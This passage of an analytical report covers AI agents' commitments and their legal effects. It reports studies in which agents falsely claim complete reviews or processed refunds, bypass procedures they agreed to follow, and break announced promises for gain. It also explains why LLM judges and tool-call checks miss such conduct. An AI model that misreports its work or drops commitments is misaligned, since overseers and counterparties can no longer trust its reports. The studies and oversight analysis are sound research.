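Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. Another adds instructions never to promise a later action without scheduling it in the same reply. The third runs the checker on each reply before the user sees it and has the model rewrite any reply the checker flags.

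| Fix | Failed replies, no tools | Failed replies, scheduler | Wrong refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| Facts in the prompt | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 8% |

A refusal is wrong if the agent could have served the request with its tools. An agent without tools makes no wrong refusals, because it can't serve any of the requests.

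The facts helped when the agent had no tools, but they did not make it use a scheduler. The instructions prevented more failures, but they also led the models to decline reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies had the best balance, although it raised wrong refusals by 5 points with the memory tool. The same checker flagged the replies and scored the rewritten ones, so some of the measured gain may come from rewriting replies that were already fine.

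Rewriting also can't add a missing tool call. With this fix, the dental lab would learn on Monday that the agent cannot promise a confirmation. That is better than hearing nothing on Thursday, but the lab would still need someone to confirm the shade.

### Work reported as done

GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record on false reports comes from short exchanges, and long tasks give an agent more work to skip. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files in tasks such as auditing a billing service's code or checking mathematical proofs. They then compared each agent's final report with its tool calls.

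The agent left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

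Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. In a separate experiment, telling agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to open more files, but when the review was still incomplete, they hid this in at least 83% of runs.

Smyth and colleagues designed large, complicated sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary correspondence. But if the practice's agent tells a supplier "We've read all the contract documents and have no objections", the results are still a reason to doubt that it has read them all.

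In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer service, where the false report goes directly to the counterparty. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one. Advani analysed 9,876 simulated conversations involving eight model families. The agents failed at the task in 1,730 and claimed success in 616 of these, or about 6% of all conversations and 36% of failures.

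Agents reported 45% of their failures as successes when working for airlines and 47% when working for shops, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may make fewer false reports when the customer can check, but three types of business are too few to show that this was the cause.

Language models that read the conversation were poor at catching false reports. Advani scored detectors by how often they ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the language-model judges scored above 0.65, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. Tang and colleagues' checker has an advantage over these judges because it compares promises with the agent's tools and tool calls.

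A false report describes something that has supposedly already happened, so it is closer than a promise to the misstatement in *Moffatt*. A customer who believes a refund is on its way may miss the deadline for disputing the charge with the card company, and could then claim that loss from the airline.

### Promises broken when it pays

An agent may break a promise that it could easily have kept, sometimes within minutes. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow a user's procedure in all ten trials and bypassed it each time. Under the default instructions, none of the six models tested followed the procedure. Compliance rose to 75% when the researcher removed the tools for delegating work, which suggests that the models were taking an available shortcut. An agent can drop a promise without breaking it if the party it was made to releases the agent, but Wei and colleagues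 found that larger models also drop promises when someone else tells them to.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models break promises for gain. Nine models played six games from economics. In each game, the model saw the actions that it and the other players had publicly announced, then privately chose what to do.

In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives its diner $10 of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5. A diner who promised to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the extra $6 is split five ways. Breaking the promise therefore leaves that diner $3.80 better off and costs each of the other four $1.20.

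The models broke 56.6% of the announcements on average across models and games, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke 72.9% when doing so would benefit the model without hurting the group, and 38.4% when it would benefit the model at the group's expense.

These announcements were weak promises. The researchers assigned them to the models, and by Searle's conditions, a model that did not choose its announcement has hardly promised anything. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payoff, and nobody punished them for breaking an announcement.

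In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds, writing a private plan before each announcement. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game about shared effort but broke 61.9% in one where somebody had to volunteer for an unpleasant task. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in the restaurant game but 15.3% in the shared-effort game. A model's record in one kind of deal is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

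In the games where models broke the most announcements, they had already included over 90% of the breaks in their private plans. In the one-shot games, most models usually gave no sign in their explanations that they knew they were breaking their word. The difference may come from the design, since only the follow-up study, which produced the 90% figure, asked models for a plan in advance.

Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the restaurant game, Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. A supplier would still have trouble planning around an agent that did this.

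### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

Since models break promises that carry no penalty, enforcement might help. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with CT-Bench, a game for two agents on a board of 16 coloured tiles. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help to reach the far corner. Players who get there earn 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. Otherwise they earn nothing.

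The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves and then refuse when payment is due. Six models each played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Without a contract, the players failed to make 32% of promised payments on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some may have failed to pay because they had run out of chips.

The agents could also negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

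| Contract | How it works | Joint score, as share of maximum | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each player decides whether to keep its promises | 77% | 60% |
| Points | Code transfers agreed points at the end | 78% | 62% |
| Tiles, in plain language | A language model decides which moves the agreement covers | 75% | 57% |
| Tiles, in code | Code makes each agreed payment automatically | 89% | 79% |

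The plain-language contracts did worst on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% with no contract. The contracts usually covered too few tiles, and agents then turned down further trades because they already had a contract. Wrong approvals were not the main cause, since the language model that applied the contracts wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves.

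With contracts in code, the agents made fewer promises outside the contract, but they were no more trustworthy and still broke 29% of those promises. The contracts helped most clearly when the partners were unequal. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where they needed each other, it averaged 0 without a contract and 54 with one in code.

Wyse and colleagues told the models to be selfish and care only about their own score. Few companies would give an assistant that instruction, but an agent told to get the lowest price has a similar incentive to abandon one supplier for a cheaper one.

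### What the principal owes

An empty commitment is one the AI agent cannot keep, though its principal often can. The practice's agent may not be running on Thursday, but a receptionist can still phone the lab, so the practice can't argue that confirming the shade was impossible.

Common-law courts excuse a party from a contract only in narrow circumstances. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall that burned down before a series of concerts, because neither side was to blame for the fire. A missing scheduler is different, because the practice chose to let that agent write to the lab. German law goes further and can treat a contract as valid even if performance was impossible from the start. The party that made the promise may then owe damages, unless it didn't know of the obstacle and wasn't responsible for not knowing.

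A promise the agent cannot keep is binding only if it meets the ordinary tests for a binding promise. Suppose the lab offered to hold the slot if the practice agreed to pay €150 for failing to confirm by noon on Thursday, and the agent accepted. If no one confirmed in time, the practice would probably owe the €150. If the agent only wrote "We'll confirm by noon" as a courtesy, the lab would have a much weaker claim. A patient who is told "Someone will call you back today" and gets no call can usually only complain.

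A company that knows its agent cannot schedule anything, but still lets it promise callbacks, is in a worse position if a customer relies on one and loses money. Tang and colleagues' checker can find such promises before the company deploys the agent, so a court might ask why the company never checked. The company also needs to know what its agent has promised. A receptionist can see from a ticket that she needs to phone the lab, but if the promise exists only in a sent message, the practice may not learn of it until the lab's invoice arrives.

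## Filings, applications and deadlines

An AI agent can file a document with a court or public office in one tool call, such as submit_form(file). Suppose a dentist has invented a mirror that doesn't fog up, and an AI agent files a US patent application for it. The upload does several things besides sending data:

- It states facts over the dentist's signature, for example that she is the inventor.
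- It fixes her position. She gets priority over a rival who files later, but she cannot add new technical details to the application afterwards.
- It starts a clock. She has 12 months to file in most other countries and keep the original date.
- It exposes her to penalties if she knowingly made false statements.

A filing can also stop a clock, as when someone sues on the last permitted day and so keeps a claim alive.

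### Court papers

*Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* governs signatures in US federal civil cases. At least one of a party's lawyers must sign every paper in his or her own name, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly supplies the signature. Anyone who signs, files or later relies on a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that to the best of their knowledge:

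- they have no improper purpose, such as causing delay,
- the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it,
- the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and
- any denials of the other side's facts have a similar basis.

Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means. Good faith does not excuse a signer who did not check the filing. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a publisher that had accused a rival of copying its directory. The publisher planted errors in its listings to catch copiers, and said it had found ten of them in the rival's book. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour on the phone and found that nine of the ten listings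 contained no error. The publisher had a lawyer, so its president did not have to sign the application to the court, but by signing he took on the duty to check it. A company president who signs a court filing based on an AI agent's research has the same duty.

Software cannot sign a filing, but it may be able to submit one. Under Rule 5 of the same rules, a filing made through a person's electronic account, with that person's name in the signature block, counts as signed by that person if they authorised it. An AI agent logged in to a lawyer's account could therefore upload the filing, and the signature would be the lawyer's. It is less clear whether a standing instruction to "file whatever is due" authorises each filing. Even if it does, a lawyer who gave that instruction would struggle to show that they had made a reasonable inquiry.

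The court can sanction the lawyer and usually the law firm as well. It cannot fine the client for the lawyer's bad legal arguments, though the client may lose the case because of them.

### Patent applications

The US Patent and Trademark Office is stricter about signing. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Based Tools in Practice* (2024) allows people to use AI tools to draft documents, complete forms and upload files. But only a natural person can sign, and the signer must enter the signature personally. Neither a secretary nor an AI tool may type it for the dentist, even on her instructions. An AI system also cannot hold an account for the filing system or register as a lawyer's support staff. The dentist's agent could fill in the form in her browser, but she would have to sign it herself.

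The office based its signature rule on Rule 11, so by signing, the dentist certifies much the same things. She has to read and check the whole document, because relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. Applicants also send the office a list of earlier inventions for the examiner to consider. Whoever signs that list must have reviewed every item on it, so the dentist cannot forward her agent's search results without reviewing them.

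The USPTO also warns about errors specific to patents. A drafting tool may add versions of the invention that the dentist never thought of. If she claims one and knows that no person contributed significantly to it, she must tell the office. If the tool leaves out how the mirror's coating works, an explanation added later may count as new matter, and she may need to file a new application with a later filing date. The office can strike a paper that breaks its rules, refer a patent lawyer for discipline or end the proceedings.

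### Tax returns and benefit claims

A person who signs a US income tax return declares under penalties of perjury that she has examined it and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. If she files electronically, she signs with a PIN, which a paid preparer can enter for her only after she has signed a form authorising it. The declaration is still hers when software transmits the return.

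If the dentist's AI agent overlooks $10,000 of income taxed at 24%, she owes the missing $2,400 plus interest. The tax authority can add a 20% penalty, here $480, if she was careless. If she wilfully signs a return that she doesn't believe to be true, she commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a taxpayer blamed tax software for his errors, and the US Tax Court said that such software is only as good as the information people put into it. This reasoning fits an AI agent less well, because the agent may collect the figures itself from emails and bank statements. That probably won't help a taxpayer who has declared that she examined the return.

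Applications for public benefits usually contain a similar declaration, and they also create duties that continue after filing. People in the US who receive Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for older and disabled people with little money, must report changes such as a new job within ten days after the end of the month they happen. If an AI agent files a truthful application in March but fails to report a job its user starts in June, the user can be in breach in July.

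### Sanctions for invented authorities

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about such filings. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, it listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Most cases in the database involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

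With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

Courts treat lawyers more harshly than people who represent themselves. Charlotin's entries dated 23 April to 6 May 2026 list monetary penalties for seven lawyers, from $1,000 to $17,200, and none for the 25 people who represented themselves. Most of those 25 received a warning, but some faced worse consequences. For example, an Iowa appeals court treated one person's arguments as waived because no valid authority supported them.

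Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Arleesha Wilson, representing a security company that was suing the city of Cleveland, filed a brief in 2025 that cited four cases that did not exist. The city told the court about two weeks later. The judge gave Wilson until September to produce the cases or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names. She admitted only under questioning that she had drafted the brief with AI and could not find the four she had cited.

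The judge fined her $7,500. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, both for the brief and for neglecting other clients, including a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

A client can also lose a case because the lawyer cited invented authorities. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. AI tools can make up evidence as well as legal authorities. In a New Mexico murder appeal, a lawyer used police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

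In these cases, people were held responsible for text that AI had written. Charlotin's database records who used AI and, where known, which tool, but not whether a person or a program submitted the document. It therefore cannot show whether an AI agent has ever filed a false court paper by itself.

A lawyer who passes on a document someone else wrote is also responsible for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility, and the judge sanctioned only the other two. A lawyer whose AI agent presents a finished brief ten minutes before a deadline can expect less sympathy, because the lawyer chose to work that way.

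People can also sign in bulk without reading. Around 2010 it emerged that employees of US mortgage companies had signed thousands of foreclosure affidavits about facts they had not checked, a practice known as robo-signing. The five largest companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement in 2012 that covered this and other abuses. Requiring a person to approve each filing therefore helps only if that person reads it.

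### Deadlines that pass in silence

When an AI agent misses a deadline, its tool-call log has no entry for the moment its principal's debts or rights changed.

| Deadline | Example | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation period | Six years to sue for breach of an ordinary contract in England | The other side can usually defeat the claim |
| Appeal date | 30 days after judgment in most US federal civil cases | The losing side can no longer appeal |
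| Cancellation window | Notice 60 days before the contract year ends | The contract runs for another year |
| End of a free trial | 14 days after sign-up | The seller charges the card |

An agent can also extend a deadline by accident. In England, a debtor who acknowledges a debt in signed writing before the limitation period ends gives the creditor a fresh six years to sue. If English law governed the purchase of 40 desks, the company had never paid, and its AI agent emailed the supplier in the fifth year to say "We know we still owe you for the desks," a court could well treat the email as an acknowledgement. The supplier would then have until the eleventh year to sue.

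A person who ignores an offer usually owes nothing, but a customer who signs up for an automatically renewing subscription agrees in advance that silence will count as acceptance. In the six-slot notation for commitments, the condition φ is that no cancellation arrives by a certain date. An AI agent that ticks the box at sign-up may therefore commit the customer to paying for next year as well as this year.

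Legislators have mostly protected consumers. Since March 2022, a standard-form consumer contract in Germany can usually renew only for an indefinite period that the customer can end with a month's notice. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule in 2024 to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main requirements took effect. Businesses have less protection. New York prevents providers of some services from enforcing an automatic renewal unless they sent a reminder 15 to 30 days before the cancellation deadline. The provider must deliver the reminder by hand or by certified mail, so an AI agent that only reads email would miss it.

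### A holiday in the wrong place

Suppose the dental practice pays $4,800 a year for imaging software. The contract renews on Tuesday 1 December 2026 unless the vendor receives notice at least ten business days earlier. The dentist is undecided and tells her AI agent to cancel at the last possible moment unless she decides to renew.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | The agent counts back ten weekdays from 1 December and schedules an email for 17 November | None yet |
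| 16 November | The last day for notice passes without a tool call | It can no longer prevent the renewal |
| 17 November | The agent emails the cancellation and reports that the job is done | None on this renewal, because the notice is a day late |
| 1 December | The contract renews | It owes $4,800 |

The agent counted Thursday 26 November as a business day, but it was Thanksgiving, a federal holiday. Without that day, the count ends on Monday 16 November. Unlike agents that promise reminders they can't send, this agent had a scheduler and used it. The only faulty tool call was the one in September, and it looked normal.

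A time zone error can cause the same loss. If the contract required notice by 5 p.m. New York time on 16 November, and the agent in Seattle scheduled the email for 4 p.m. local time, the vendor would receive it two hours late.

US federal courts count days differently, including weekends and holidays and extending a period only if its last day falls on one. An agent that used the vendor's method to count a 30-day appeal period would get about six weeks. For electronic filing in a federal trial court, the last day normally ends at midnight in the court's time zone. But the federal appeals court in Philadelphia has required most filings by 5 p.m. Eastern time since 2023, so an agent that knows only the general rule could file up to seven hours late.

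### Relief for a missed deadline

The practice can ask the vendor to accept the late notice, but the vendor doesn't have to. Courts usually enforce notice periods in contracts as written, but they make exceptions. In *J.N.A. Realty v. Cross Bay Chelsea* (1977), a restaurant had forgotten to renew its lease on time. New York's highest court held that the restaurant could still keep its premises if it would otherwise lose a substantial investment and the delay had not harmed the landlord. The dental practice has a weaker case because it gets a year of working software for its $4,800.

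US judges can excuse many missed court deadlines if the cause was "excusable neglect". In *Pioneer v. Brunswick* (1993), a lawyer filed his clients' claims in a bankruptcy case 20 days late. The Supreme Court said that judges should consider the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it (including whether the late party could have prevented it) and whether that party acted in good faith. The Court excused the delay by five votes to four, largely because the court's notice of the deadline was unclear and the delay had harmed nobody. It gave little weight to the lawyer's explanation that he was busy leaving his firm. The Court also held that clients are responsible for their lawyers' neglect, so a principal would find it hard to avoid responsibility for its own software.

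*Pincay v. Andrews* (2004) involved the mistake closest to one an AI agent might make. A paralegal who kept a law firm's calendar misread the rule and told a lawyer that he had 60 days to appeal instead of 30. The trial judge forgave the late appeal. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision, noting that lawyers now routinely delegate such work, but said it would have had little reason to reverse a refusal either. A lawyer whose AI agent counts the days wrongly would also depend on a judge's discretion, and might have to explain why nobody checked the date.

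Judges have no discretion over some deadlines. Keith Bowles, a prisoner in Ohio, missed the date to appeal a federal ruling. A judge reopened the time to appeal on 10 February 2004 and gave him until 27 February. Bowles filed on 26 February, but the statute allowed only 14 days, which had ended on 24 February. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that his appeal was too late. The 14-day limit, set by Congress, restricted the appeals court's power to hear the case, so no court could make an exception, even for someone who had followed a judge's order. An AI agent that relied on the date in that order would have made the same mistake.

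Later decisions have narrowed the rule. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2017), the Court held that a time limit that appears in court rules but not in a statute does not limit a court's power in this way. In *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), a law firm challenged a tax decision one day late. The Court held that even this statutory deadline could allow exceptions, because Congress had not clearly tied it to the Tax Court's power. An agent can't tell from the number of days which kind of deadline it is handling.

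Taxpayers can be penalized for a late return even if they relied on a professional to file it. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor had repeatedly asked his lawyer about the estate's tax return, which the lawyer filed three months late because his office had left the date off its calendar. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty, reasoning that anyone can find out a filing date and make sure to meet it. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), a federal appeals court applied the same rule to electronic returns that an accountant had failed to submit three years in a row. Courts would probably treat taxpayers who leave the filing to an AI agent no better.

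### Acting at the right time

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in AI agents with an adapted version of Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study memory in older people and patients.

The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities. It also sees a menu of other actions and must choose any that are due. The week contains 81 scored tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens, mixed with 74 decoys. Some messages cancel, change or reschedule a task. The clock, email and nine other sources of information stay hidden unless the agent checks them. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that an agent that checked everything could complete every task on time.

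The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. If three tasks are due and the agent does one of them plus a decoy, it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%.

Eight models went through the same week in several set-ups:

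| Set-up | Average F1 | Wrong actions, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60.0% | 199 |
| Agent keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 |
| Agent can switch on periodic prompts to check for news | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic prompt every hour | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic prompt every half hour | 57.8% | 489 |
| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 |

The abstract presents 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but it is the average for all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest result in the study.

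More frequent prompts helped agents notice some due tasks, but they also led to many more wrong actions. Acting too soon can do as much harm as forgetting to act, for example if the agent cancels the imaging software in September while the dentist is still deciding.

Agents did worst when they had to look for the cue to act. With optional prompts, they completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but 10.0% of those that depended on another hidden source. When the cue arrived by email, no set-up completed more than 6.2% of tasks, though that figure seems to be based on only two tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 never checked the library's messages and so missed a pickup that had become due.

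No set-up completed more than half of the tasks that agents had to remember from an earlier day, or more than 47.2% of those that a later message had changed. One agent, based on Qwen3-32B, checked the clock at the right moment and took its routine medicine, but forgot a task that someone had moved to 11:00. An appeal date that a court changes by email combines several of these difficulties.

The agents had no scheduler that could carry out a task at a set time. An agent with one doesn't need to remember a date after entering it correctly, so the results for fixed times probably understate what a well-equipped agent can do. A scheduler helps much less when the date depends on a message the agent hasn't read yet.

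Better record-keeping also reduces missed tasks. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, gave agents a store of pending intentions, each linked to the messages behind it. At each step, the agent decided separately whether new information made any of them due. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench from 52.2% to 76.0% and reduced the share of tasks it missed from 56.8% to 24.7%.

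The store drops a one-off task once the agent has acted on it. Bei and colleagues caution that acting does not prove that the user's goal has been met. In the imaging example, the store would drop the cancellation task on 17 November, when the agent sent the late email.

### Speaking up without being asked

A user may never ask for a reminder. A dentist might mention in March that the practice will change imaging systems in December, then in November ask the agent to order a year's supply of parts for the old one. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models bring up the relevant earlier fact without being asked, using 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. In one, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and then says "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. The benchmark tests only what models write in a reply, not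 whether they make the right tool call.

Each scenario has a plain version and a version in which the user makes another request at the critical moment. Many also have a version in which the problem has already gone away, so the model should not mention it. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies.

| Model | Spoke up, plain version | Spoke up, with another request | Rightly gave no reminder |
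|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 rarely failed to give a needed reminder, but it gave an unnecessary one in more than half of the cases where the problem had gone away. A user who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore all reminders, including those about real deadlines.

A model can fail to raise information that it can still recall when asked. When Zhang and colleagues put a direct question at the end of a conversation of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time. Without the question, it raised the information in under 40% of cases, compared with over 90% in the shortest conversations. An AI agent may therefore correctly tell a dentist when her contract renews if she asks, but let the date pass without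 mentioning it if she doesn't.

In scenarios about times and deadlines, GPT-4.1 warned the user 58.7% of the time when the user had only mentioned the relevant fact, and 81.1% of the time when the user had also asked in advance for a warning. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the rates were 25.9% and 58.0%. A memory system that searched past messages for relevant ones did worse than giving GPT-4.1 the whole conversation, because a message like "I've arrived" shares few words with an earlier remark about a cello.

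Both benchmarks tested models older than GPT-6.1 Sol, and current agents may do better. Neither tests whether an agent still has permission to act when the time comes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between conversations, identifies this as a gap in research and points out that a scheduled action authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. If the dentist tells a colleague in October that she wants to keep the imaging software, and nobody tells the agent, an on-time cancellation on 16 November would end a contract she meant to renew.

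## Why the tool call does not show the commitment

The email sent on 17 November was one day too late to stop the dental practice's imaging contract from renewing. A tool call sending the same email on 16 November would have looked identical apart from the date. This is a problem for anyone who supervises an AI agent by inspecting its tool calls, an otherwise convenient approach because ordinary code can check each call before running it.

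### Identical calls, different results

| Tool call | When it creates or changes an obligation | When it doesn't | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| click("OK") | A pop-up says that pressing OK accepts the new terms | A pop-up says that the office is closed on Monday | The page |
| send_message(supplier, "Yes, please") | The supplier has offered to deliver 40 desks at €300 each | The supplier has offered to send its free catalogue | Earlier messages |
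| send_message(seller, "We accept") | The seller of a $900 printer knows of no spending limit | The agent has already told the seller that its limit is $500 | What the seller knows about the agent's authority |
| send_message(vendor, "Please cancel our contract") | It is the last day for notice | It is a day later | The time |
| send_message(buyer, "You can have 40 desks at €300 each until Friday") | Under German law, the seller must normally keep the offer open | Under English law, the seller can normally withdraw it until the buyer accepts | The governing law |

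Let c be the call, including its inputs, and s everything else about the situation. Let O(c, s) be 1 if an obligation arises and 0 if not. A rule based only on the call gives the same answer, f(c), in every situation. If O(c, s₁) = 1 and O(c, s₂) = 0, then f(c) must be wrong in one of those situations.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If the rule stops "Yes, please" with probability p, it misses the order for desks with probability 1 − p and needlessly stops the request for a catalogue with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

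How much this matters depends on how often a call creates an obligation. If it does so in a share q of its uses, any rule based only on the call is wrong in at least the smaller of q and 1 − q of them. Suppose one in five "Yes, please" messages accepts an offer. The rule with the fewest errors lets every message through without review, so it is wrong 20% of the time, and each error is an unreviewed commitment.

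The call is still useful as evidence. The text "We accept your offer of 40 desks at €300 each" is a strong sign of a contract, whoever receives it. But people in business, and AI agents that write for them, often answer in a few words, which may not show a commitment on their own. The tool's name is much weaker evidence than the text, because send_message is used for both orders and thank-you notes.

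Some commitments involve no tool call. A customer-service chatbot's answer is usually plain output that the website displays, so a check on tool calls would miss a promise of a refund. Tang and colleagues compare empty promises to calls to nonexistent tools, except that the model makes no call and only writes as though it had the tool. There is even less to inspect when a commitment arises because an agent missed a deadline.

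### A thousand messages

Suppose an AI agent sends 1,000 messages in a month, 50 of which create commitments, and the company can hold some messages for a person to check. A rule based on the tool's name has to hold all 1,000 or none. A detector that reads each message's text can be more selective. Suppose it catches 70% of the commitments (its recall) and wrongly holds 5% of the other 950 messages.

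| Rule | Commitments caught | Commitments missed | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every send_message | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Stop no send_message | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Text detector | 35 | 15 | about 48 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. At a minute per message, a person would need almost 17 hours to check every message. Checking only the 83 or so that the detector stops would take less than an hour and a half, but 15 commitments would go unchecked.

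If commitments are rarer, a smaller share of the detector's stops is justified. If 10 in 1,000 messages made a commitment, the detector would catch 7 of them and stop about 50 harmless messages, so only about one stop in eight would be justified.

The count also gives every commitment the same weight. The 35 that the detector catches could be promises to call back, while the 15 it misses could include a €12,000 order. The detector is most likely to miss short replies, because their text contains neither a price nor a promise. Tang and colleagues' checker has higher recall, but it looks for promises that the agent can't keep, not for binding ones.

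### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Tools can also come with labels. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the application that runs the AI agent, sends the agent's calls to the server. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The project's blog post on these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains what they mean and what clients should assume when a hint is missing.

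| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | If the author gives no hint | Suitable value for send_message |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | No |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | Yes | Yes |

The values in the last column apply equally to "Thanks for the catalogue" and "Yes, we accept" because the same tool sends both messages.

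The destructive hint can even be misleading. The post recommends setting it to "no" for operations that only add something, and sending an email adds a message. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client that asks only about destructive tools would ask before the purchasing agent deleted an old spreadsheet, but not before it agreed by email to pay €12,000 for desks.

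A read-only tool call can still create obligations. Verio's database queries were read-only, yet the court held Verio to the database owner's terms. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would have sent all of those queries without asking the user.

The open-world hint comes closest to showing a commitment, since a commitment needs another party. But it describes what the tool can reach, and one of its main uses is to warn that the tool may return untrusted content. A web search is open-world and normally creates no debt. Combining the hint with "not read-only" excludes searches but still includes every outgoing message. The idempotent hint can help a client avoid placing the same order twice after a lost connection, but it doesn't show that the first order created a debt.

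A server's author may also label a tool wrongly. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. During the original design discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The problem is more serious for commitments than for deleted files, because a shop that runs its own server profits if agents sign up for subscriptions without pausing, and so has a reason not to label that tool as risky.

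The project could add a fifth hint, "creates an obligation". A client could act on this hint by showing the user the terms and waiting, so it would pass one of the tests that the post proposes for new hints. It would work well for a tool such as sign_contract(document). For send_message, the tool's author would still have to choose a single value to cover every message.

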